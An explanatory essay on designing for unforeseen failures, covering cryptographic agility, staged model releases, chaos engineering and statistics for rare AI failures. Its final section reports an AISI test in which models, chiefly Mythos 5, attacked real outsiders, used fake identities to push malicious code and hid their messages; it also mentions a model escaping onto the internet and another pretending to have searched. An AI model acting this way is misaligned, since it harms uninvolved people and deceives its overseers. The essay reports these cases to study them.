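Computer security is a current test of designs that can change, with AI as the source of the disruption. Public-key cryptography lets people who have never met exchange secrets and check each other's signatures. It depends on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve, but nobody has proved that they will stay hard. Cryptographic agility means building systems so that their owners can swap one algorithm for another without rebuilding everything else.

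On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had independently found flaws in some of the cryptography the internet relies on, through tests of unreleased models. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they had existed all along. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public. They told the US government first, named no algorithms, and are withholding their methods.

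Governments had spent years preparing for quantum computers, which could break today's most common public-key algorithms, and the US standards agency, NIST, had already published replacements known as post-quantum standards. According to the two companies, the new findings don't affect those standards, which rest on different mathematics. The replacements engineers had prepared for quantum computers also happened to suit a different threat.

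There was also a warning sign in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Claude had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no live system used. The next day, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work, because engineers were already moving to new algorithms and could still choose among them.

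### When the replacement also looks weaker

The option looked a little less secure in the week of the announcement. On 30 November, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two main post-quantum standards. Lattices are regular grids of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, judges that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, against even the weakest versions of the standards. Previously known attacks need vastly fewer operations but are still far beyond anyone's reach.

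The attack matters because, as one dimension of the problem increases, security against quantum computers rises much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The group expects improvements to the attack but doesn't know whether they will ever threaten real systems. It advises everyone to continue moving away from the old algorithms, since quantum computers could break those with far less effort.

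A company that replaces one built-in algorithm with another may later have to replace the new one too. The review group therefore recommends systems whose owners can replace algorithms quickly, and asks NIST to approve more standards based on different designs. Otto (2026) notes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that NIST has already chosen a backup, HQC, which is based on different mathematics.

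The group also encourages hybrids, which combine two algorithms with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker has to break both. A hybrid protects data even while a weakness in one algorithm is still secret, whereas an owner can only swap an algorithm after learning that something is wrong with it.

### What agility requires

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised owners of national security systems to list the public-key algorithms they use, modernise the systems that manage keys, and decide what to do about equipment that cannot be updated. In its advisory, the NSA treats the ability to replace an algorithm as at least as important as the algorithm's strength.

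Listing where cryptography is used is hard because it is inside payment terminals, door locks, medical devices and software from suppliers that no longer exist. After that, programmers have to separate the choice of algorithm from the rest of the code. Messages need a label identifying the algorithm used, and room for larger keys. A common elliptic-curve public key takes 32 bytes, while one for ML-KEM's middle security level takes 1,184, so a device with a fixed space for the smaller key can't make the change, however well its programmers planned for it.

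Agility also brings risks, because two computers that can choose between algorithms can end up with a bad one. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker who intercepted a connection could make many browsers and servers fall back on deliberately weak keys, a leftover from US export rules of the 1990s. WireGuard, a program for private network connections, avoids this by offering no choice of algorithms. Its owners can still change the design, but if an algorithm fails, every user has to install a new version quickly, and CrowdStrike's outage showed how much damage a faulty update can do when it spreads fast. A company can reduce this conflict between speed and safety by rehearsing the change on a small group of machines before it needs to make it everywhere.

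Nor can a swap protect messages that somebody has already copied. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the agency's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted communications now. The cryptographer Michele Mosca gave a simple rule for this. If x is the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years a migration will take and z the years until somebody can break the old algorithm, there is a problem whenever

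x + y > z

A hospital may need to keep patient records secret for 20 years. If it takes five years to replace its encryption algorithm and the old one is broken ten years from now, an eavesdropper can eventually read five years of records while they are still sensitive. An agile design that takes one year to change reduces this to one year of records. Some exposure remains because the records must stay secret for longer than the old algorithm will last.

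### How long migrations take

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Otto reports that Google's target is 2029, and an executive order has moved the US government's deadline from 2035 to 2030. Earlier migrations give reasons to doubt these plans.

| Old algorithm | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| DES, for encrypting data | In 1998 a machine costing under $250,000 found a key in less than three days | US government rules allowed a version that applies DES three times to encrypt new data until the end of 2023 |
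| MD5, for checking that a file is genuine | In 2004 researchers produced different files with the same MD5 fingerprint | In 2012 the Flame spyware used this weakness to forge a Microsoft certificate |
| SHA-1, a successor to MD5 | In 2005 researchers published a theoretical attack | Major browsers stopped trusting SHA-1 website certificates in 2017, and US agencies have until the end of 2030 to stop using it |

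The move from SHA-1 was slow even though a suitable replacement already existed. NIST had approved the stronger SHA-2 family in 2002, three years before the attack, but websites and browsers took 12 years after the attack to finish switching to it.

Migration can go faster when a few organisations control both ends of a connection. The network company Cloudflare began offering post-quantum key exchange to its customers' websites in 2022. By late 2025, more than half of the human traffic Cloudflare handled used it, mainly because browser makers had turned it on through automatic updates. Anthropic and OpenAI are in a similar position, with modern software and large engineering teams, but a water company with 20-year-old controllers is not. Chris Hickman, chief security officer at the security firm Keyfactor, told Otto that operators of critical infrastructure would struggle most because they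 may lack the money and staff.

Such an operator can most cheaply gain the ability to change its cryptography when it next buys equipment. From 1 January 2027, new products bought for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. The rule would be more useful against unforeseen weaknesses if it also required suppliers to show that they could replace those algorithms in products already in use.

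### Staged release as an option

AI developers can also keep the option of changing course. On 1 September, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly but limit the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If the testers find something alarming, OpenAI can still withhold those capabilities from everyone else. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this option.

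The value of a staged release depends on whether anyone will stop it. In an invented case, a model would bring $100 million in benefits if it is sound, but it has a 5% chance of a fault that would do $3 billion of damage. A trial with a small group costs $10 million in delay and has an 80% chance of revealing the fault if it exists. The outcomes below are averages for society as a whole.

| Release | Average outcome |
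|---|---|
| To everyone at once | −$55 million |
| Staged, and the company always acts on a bad result | +$55 million |
| Staged, and it acts half the time | −$5 million |
| Staged, and it never acts | −$65 million |

If nobody will act on the results, the trial only adds cost and delay. The company's costs and benefits may also differ from society's. If most of the $3 billion loss would fall on other people, the company would pay for stopping while they received most of the benefit.

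De Neufville and colleagues avoid this problem in the garage example by assuming that the owner follows the two-year rule. Real owners can hesitate, and a company that doubts it will act when the time comes can commit to acting in advance. Strictly speaking, that commitment turns the option into an obligation, at least under the conditions the company has named.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

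Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI describes it as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on every developer. If one paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It will follow those recommendations where it is confident that other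 relevant developers are doing so too.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new policy. The thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't establish that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Government action had been slow, and some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company. For example, RAND had called its highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

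Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who objected to the company "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In Homer, Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. Critics of Anthropic's new safety policy think an AI company is in much the same position. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now regard any AI company's safety promises as worthless.

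The collective action argument is strong when a rival is close behind and careless. But it would excuse dropping almost any burdensome safeguard, and Anthropic concedes in its policy that the situation the policy describes "has not yet arisen", so the company gave up the promise before it had faced the choice. The ambiguity of the thresholds is a better reason to change the policy, though Anthropic could equally have responded to it by pausing by default whenever it could not show that a threshold was still some way off.

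A fixed promise also fails to cover dangers nobody has listed. A discovery in cryptography, for example, would not have triggered a promise tied to biological weapons. A company that keeps its discretion can respond even to a danger that no threshold covers, if its leaders are willing to.

### Slowing down without a promise

Anthropic's later conduct gives some evidence about that willingness. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up (Amodei, 2026). On 30 November the company delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. It could extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January.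 It was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI's pause that autumn, by contrast, followed a model's escape onto the internet.

So a company can pause without having promised to, and the immediate penalty may be smaller than the February argument implied. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, but that is one morning's trading, and six weeks is a short delay for a company that is ahead. This pause is much weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if pausing meant losing its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei still calls a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

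In September, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all, and pointed out that the company calling for a slower race was winning it. A regulator with the power to order a pause would have less to lose from a pause than an AI company would, but it would know less about the models and would have to act before the chance had passed. In June, Amodei (2026) had written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that measures to preserve "optionality", such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports, were insufficient. Safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on these measures.

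One of Amodei's November proposals would require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Because the wait would be the default, nobody would need the courage to call a halt, and it would apply whatever danger the model turned out to pose. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which seems too short to be much use. OpenAI needed two weeks in August just to get from preliminary evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities to a firm conclusion, so a 14-day wait could end before anyone had started on the safeguards.

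## Testing for failures nobody has listed

A company that delays a release, or builds something it can change later, gains time to fix faults, but it has to find them first. Engineers can look for unlisted faults by deliberately breaking part of a system and watching for effects nobody predicted. They can also run the system many times and estimate from the results how often it will fail in ways they haven't yet seen.

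### Breaking things on purpose at Netflix

Netflix streams video from thousands of servers, and its engineers change the software and its settings hundreds of times a day. A program called Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours. It was meant to push engineers to design services that could survive the loss of any one server, and *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) reports that they now do so routinely. Netflix later began testing for larger failures, including the loss of a whole region of Amazon's data centres, which it simulates in a monthly exercise called Chaos Kong.

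Basiri and the other Netflix engineers named this practice chaos engineering. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a short statement of the method, treats each test as an experiment with a control group. The table shows how the method applies to Netflix's bookmark service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching.

| Step | Bookmark experiment |
|---|---|
| Define normal output | The number of videos that users start each second |
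| Predict that it will hold | People can still watch videos without bookmarks |
| Break something in live operation | Every request to the bookmark service fails for 1% of users |
| Limit the damage | Software ends the experiment if too many of them can't start a video |
| Compare | Another random 1% of users, whose bookmarks still work |

The first step matters most for unforeseen failures. The number of videos started each second follows a regular daily pattern, so an unexpected drop means something is wrong, whatever the cause. An engineer who watched only the bookmark service would miss damage elsewhere.

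Netflix experiments on the live system because no test copy reproduces it fully. Its engineers had seen a type of failure in which a service returned a temporary error, another program stored the error as if it were a valid answer, and later users received it too. Testing either program alone would not have revealed the problem. Other companies may be more cautious. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing on the practice, found surprisingly few sources that discuss experiments on live systems, although such experiments are one of the practice's main principles.

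### What the experiments found

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a later system that chooses and runs experiments by itself. Its experiments showed that some services their owners considered optional were more important to the business than intended. They also revealed several badly set timeouts, which are limits on how long a program waits for an answer.

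In one experiment, Netflix's engineers delayed a service's responses by about 0.9 seconds. The program that called the service had a fixed number of workers and such a long timeout that all of them were soon waiting, so it rejected new requests. For example, suppose a program has ten workers and each request normally takes a tenth of a second. The program can handle 100 requests a second. If each request takes a full second, it can handle only ten, so a load of 50 requests a second goes from half its capacity to five times its capacity. The engineers fixed the fault by shortening the timeout.

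The evidence comes from the people who built the tools, and they don't compare outages with and without the experiments. They found some mismatched timeouts by displaying all the settings on one screen, which takes less work and is safer than breaking anything. Few teams used the tool regularly when it was voluntary. After the central team began to generate experiments automatically, it had to check by hand whether each apparent weakness was real.

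The experiments themselves can cause harm. Netflix runs them only on weekdays between 9 am and 5 pm, and together they may affect no more than 5% of the traffic in any region. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius*, a chapter from a book on the method, reports that some experiments still set off cascading failures that reached more users than planned, and engineers had to stop them. It also notes that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster began with a test of a backup power source for the reactor's coolant pumps. A hospital can't cut power to 1% of its ventilators as an experiment, but it could cut power to an empty ward.

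### Emergency exercises

In a GameDay, engineers inject failures on a planned day and under full control, according to *Principles of Antifragile Software* (2014). Emergency planners have long run similar exercises, mainly to test people and plans.

In July 2004, officials in Louisiana practised their response to an imaginary hurricane, Pam, that flooded New Orleans and forced about a million people to leave. When Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, many of the resulting plans were unfinished. In 2016 the British government held Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic, and concluded that the country's plans were inadequate for a severe one. Officials had not acted on many of the lessons when Covid-19 arrived. A smaller exercise in 2016, Alice, had dealt with a coronavirus, but a public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic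 because its planning had concentrated on influenza.

Exercises find real weaknesses, but somebody then has to pay to correct them. Exercises also tend to repeat the disaster planners already fear. At NYU Langone, running the rooftop generators on a dry day would not have revealed the danger in the basement. If engineers had switched off the basement circuits, even for a reason unrelated to floods, they would have discovered the danger by seeing which wards lost power.

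### Testers break only what they think of breaking

The tester chooses what to break in these experiments. The Netflix engineers recommend using any input "which you think could potentially disrupt" normal operation. Supporters nevertheless claim, as in O'Reilly's *Resilience in Software and Systems*, that experiments uncover unknown failures, though software can fail in more ways than anyone could list.

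The claim is partly right, because a tester can inject a familiar fault and discover an unfamiliar consequence. One injected fault can also stand in for many causes. Faulty code makes a service return errors, and running out of memory or network capacity slows it down, so Basiri and colleagues mostly make services return errors or respond slowly instead of simulating each cause. Planners who start from the loss of a function, whatever caused it, rely on the same idea.

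But the substitution can fail. In one Netflix experiment, a service returned errors and the rest of the system coped. In a later incident, every server for that service had disappeared from the directory other programs use to find it. The tool could inject only one type of error at each point, so nobody had tested that case.

Software can test for failures that a tester would not think of. *Feedback-based, Automated Failure Testing of Microservice-based Applications* (2019) describes lineage-driven fault injection, which starts with a successful result and works backwards to find what could have prevented it. If a page loaded because a program could read the data from either a temporary store or the main database, only the failure of both would have stopped it, so the software tests that pair. This method can expose faults that random testing misses, and Netflix adapted it for its own services.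 Combinations of faults multiply as quickly as combinations of hazards, and *FastFI* (2026) proposes a faster way to search them. Somebody still has to choose the kind of fault, such as a failed request between services, before the software can search every combination of it.

### What a clean test record means

A tester who has found no failures can still use statistics to put an upper limit on the failure rate, even when nobody knows what the failures would be.

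Let p be the chance that a single trial fails. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this result the rule of three. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one tester in 20 would see no failures.

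Suppose the online shop tries its AI agent on 3,000 typical changes and none causes harm. The upper limit on the rate of harmful changes is then 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Because the agent makes 1,000 changes a day, the shop still can't rule out an average of one harmful change a day. To be equally confident that the average is no more than one a year, it would need about 1.1 million trials without harm.

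The limit is unusually helpful here because it covers every kind of failure, listed or not. But the tester has to recognise a failure when one happens, and a change that corrupts next year's tax records may look like a success. The trials must also resemble the agent's real work and be independent, so running the same 30 tests 100 times is not equivalent to running 3,000 different ones.

### A million years of testing

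In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) asked how long this kind of testing would take for software that controls an aircraft or a reactor. Designers may aim for a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours.

| Copies on test at once | Expected time until the first failure |
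|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure is also too little evidence to distinguish a good program from one ten times worse. In Butler and Finelli's example, a reasonable statistical test requires waiting for three failures, which would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

Engineers can try to predict a program's failure rate by tracking how it falls as they remove bugs, then extending the trend. In one experiment, the chance of failure fell from 98% to 0.08% over six versions. If the trend continued, the engineers would have to remove about 17 bugs to reach a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, assuming the program handled only one input a minute. The last of those bugs would appear about once in 22 billion test cases. Finding it would take 42 years even if testing ran 1,000 times faster than normal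 use.

Combining several versions of the software wouldn't solve the problem either, because versions often fail together and confirming that they don't would take just as long. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can't establish that software is this reliable.

A tester with good independent reasons to trust a program, such as a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, might reasonably accept fewer trials. Most of the confidence would then come from those reasons, and the proof would not help if the specification was wrong. In practice, aviation authorities judge critical software largely by how its developers wrote, reviewed and checked it. Testing is feasible for the much higher failure rates that people tolerate in most AI products. About 30,000 trials without a failure are enough to support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000.

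### Failure types seen only once

The rule of three applies only when a test produces no failures, but a long test of an AI model nearly always produces some. The tester can fix those but still needs to know how often users will meet other types of failure. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. They were estimating the chance of meeting something new, such as a word absent from the text they had already seen.

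In the Good–Turing estimate,

chance that the next run shows a new failure type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / n

To see why, suppose that each run shows at most one failure, and imagine that any one of the n runs had come last. It would have shown a new type of failure only if no other run had shown that type. The fraction of runs for which this is true is the number whose failure type appeared only once, divided by n. The next run should have about the same chance of showing a new type.

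If 12 types of failure each appear exactly once in 10,000 test runs, the estimated chance that another run will show a type not seen in the test is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. At ten million uses a day, about 12,000 would show such a failure.

These failures can't all be of one type, because a type that occurred in 0.12% of runs would almost certainly have appeared during the test. They might instead come from 120 types that each occur once in 100,000 runs. Each type would then appear about 100 times on the first day, so staff who examined that day's failures could identify nearly all the types. This is a strong reason to monitor a product closely after release, provided that no single failure is disastrous.

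The estimate doesn't measure how harmful the new types would be. It also depends on how testers sort failures into types. A tester who counts all invoice errors as one type will find fewer rare types than one who separates them by cause. If no type appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, which would be far too reassuring after a short test.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used a different calculation to limit how often any new type of misbehaviour could occur in ChatGPT. Their software examined about 700,000 responses from the real use of GPT-5.4 and found no new type. They assumed that the search would notice any type that appeared at least ten times, and that there were no more than ten new types. For 95% confidence overall, the limit for each type is then about 20/n instead of 3/n, where n is the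 number of responses examined, or 0.00286%. At ten million uses a day, one type of misbehaviour could still occur up to 286 times a day without exceeding the limit.

That bound is useful, but it depends on software detecting something it was never told to look for. The researchers' only evidence for this assumption was that their search would have caught "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. They call this evidence limited because the behaviour was fairly common.

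### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Developers who already know which behaviour they fear can learn more from a small test than ordinary sampling would reveal. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that when a behaviour is much rarer than one in n, a test of n runs will almost always miss it, so the tester can't distinguish a chance of one in ten billion from a chance ten billion times smaller.

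Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a model's answers vary. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times may comply the next time. For each query, they measure the probability of a harmful answer, either by asking repeatedly or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to its words. They then look at how the worst queries get worse as the sample grows. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds, they found that for large n

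−ln Q(n) ≈ c × n⁻ᵏ

where c and k are constants fitted to the ten worst queries in the test. In this invented example, the first two rows come from a test and the rest are forecasts.

| Worst query in | −ln Q | Chance that it produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the value in the middle column by the same factor, here 0.75. A developer who tested only 1,000 queries could predict that among 100,000 users, somebody will probably find a request that works about one time in 50.

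Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on older Claude models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts for the worst query were that accurate 72% of the time, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. An error of a factor of ten is large in engineering, but a forecast that close is often enough to distinguish a behaviour that will appear next week from one that probably never will.

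They also found that the total risk can be high even when each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Later researchers have tried to measure rare probabilities directly. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that it takes about ten million ordinary runs to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10%. But failures are often concentrated in a few inputs. In one set of school mathematics problems, about 82% of a small model's failures came when a particular fraction was 2/7. The researchers' software learns where failures are common and tests those inputs more often. To correct for the extra testing, it gives those failures less weight, so if it tests an input 50 times as often as it would occur naturally,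 it counts each failure as a fiftieth. This reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. Some failures have to occur before the software can learn where they are concentrated, though, and the researchers left out problems on which a model hardly ever failed.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. To estimate how often a model produces an absurdly long answer, for example, they keep the tenth of prompts with the longest answers, generate similar prompts, and again keep the tenth with the longest answers. If a fifth of the answers pass the limit after three rounds, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02%. They produced estimates with as few as 200 runs, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But their software builds the prompts from random numbers,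 and the results depend on how it does this. They warn that the probabilities are useful for comparing models but are not estimates of what will happen in real use.

The two approaches can work together. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests feeding direct measurements for individual rare events into forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared methods for generating realistic examples of a rare behaviour and found none that was both efficient and faithful to what the model would do. No earlier training method beat simply sampling until enough real examples turned up and then training a model on them.

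### Right once and right every time

Even easy questions can expose unreliability if a model has to answer them repeatedly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), published by Google researchers in November 2026, tested 18 models this way on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. To pass a family, a model has to get all 16 answers right, four for each question.

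| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

These five averaged about 97% on single tries and 86% on whole families. If their mistakes had been scattered at random, they would have passed only about 60% of the families, since 0.97 to the 16th power is about 0.6. Their failures were therefore concentrated in particular questions, as they were on the mathematics problems. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, which asking again would not fix. Misreading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

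The 86% doesn't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues built every family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, and kept only variants that had also caused a failure. Individual human testers made mistakes too, answering the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time even after the researchers had removed those that fewer than three of four testers solved. Nobody asked the testers to answer 16 times in a row, so the exam doesn't show that people are more consistent than the best models.

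The results on variants are more worrying for anyone relying on tests. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three questions required the same reasoning but produced 11 wrong answers in total. A developer who had tested only those three would have concluded that the models could do the task.

### When use stops resembling the test

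All of these estimates assume that the test is a fair sample of future use. Jones and colleagues state this openly and leave changes in use to later research. Suppose a share s of real uses is unlike anything in the test, and nobody knows how the model behaves there. After n clean trials, the most a cautious tester can say is that

failure rate < (1 − s) × 3/n + s

With 3,000 clean trials and 2% of uses outside the test, the limit is about 2.1%. Three million clean trials would lower it only to about 2%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the untested uses, so spending more on the same kind of test would barely lower the limit.

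The failure rate of an unchanged model can also rise when the mix of familiar uses changes. Suppose a model fails on 5% of legal questions and 0.01% of everything else. If legal questions make up 1% of the test, the overall failure rate is 0.06%. If a law firm's staff then start using the model and legal questions rise to 10% of its use, the failure rate becomes 0.51%, more than eight times as high.

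OpenAI's deployment simulation is a serious attempt to make the test resemble real use. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, their forecasts were no better on average than assuming that each misbehaviour's rate would not change. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, where they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated system and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix.

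People's use of a model may be harder to reproduce. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more during a single model's life than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during that time. The sample excluded business customers, developers who connect to the models directly, coding agents and conversations with attached files. Those groups include many of the uses in which an AI model can do the most damage.

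Attackers deliberately make future conversations differ from past ones. A prompt that would occur by chance once in a billion conversations poses a negligible risk until somebody finds it and posts it online. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it. And when a developer gives a model a new tool, old conversations contain no examples of its use. Williams and colleagues concede that even a sample weighted towards dangerous cases would miss a risk of this kind.

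Developers can reduce the problem by testing on recent conversations and continuing to measure after release. The online shop could examine its agent's last 10,000 real changes, which is ten days' work, and count the failure types that appeared only once. A rising count would suggest that the agent was meeting new situations, even if the overall failure rate looked steady. But the shop would have to restart the count whenever it installed a new model or gave the agent another tool, and it would know very little for the first few days.

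## Why advanced AI strains these methods

A clean test record provides little evidence of how a model will behave once its work no longer resembles the test. The other methods also assume that certain facts about the system and its surroundings will not change. Engineers seldom mention these assumptions because ropes, dams and trains usually satisfy them.

| Assumption | A method that depends on it | A case where it holds |
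|---|---|---|
| The system has stated operating conditions | A safety margin, measured from an expected load | A rope meant for loads of up to 4 tonnes |
| Failures don't respond to safeguards | Backups and barriers | Flood water doesn't search for the basement |
| The makers understand how the system works | Hazard analysis, and repairs that remove a cause | A relief valve that sticks open |
| Conditions change more slowly than people learn | Signposts, and rules written after accidents | A sea rising by 1 centimetre a year |
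| People can survive and study the first failure | Improvisation, and experiments on live systems | The loss of one of Netflix's servers |

Frontier AI is unusual because it can strain all five of these assumptions at once. Ordinary systems break some of them too. For example, burglars respond to locks, and drivers with better brakes go faster.

### A test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had such a case in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, staff gave seven models a hacking exercise, such as finding protected data inside a simulated computer network, and ran it 122 times. In ten runs, a model acted against real people or organisations on the internet who had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

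In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model kept going until it reached the preset limit on run length. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

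The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI concludes that it did so in pursuit of the task. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, which made the task harder. That mistake is only part of the explanation, because in other runs a model targeted outsiders even though it had the instructions it needed.

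### What the replays showed

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had only been misled, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI by replaying the incident without an internet connection (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

An agent on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, and let the model continue while software simulated responses from the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm anyone.

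After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with 16 statements. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 31%.

The model often justified itself with poor inferences. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a person who uses such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning". AISI cautioned that the reasoning may have caused the behaviour or merely justified a plan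 already under way (Tech Times UK, *AI Showed No Mercy*, 2026).

When Anthropic ran its own replays, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2% of continuations from the middle or later stages of the attack, and in 5% of replays with added evidence that the developers were real, according to Tech Times UK. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

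AISI also built 100 simulated exercises of the same general kind to find out whether other models would behave this way.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
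| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
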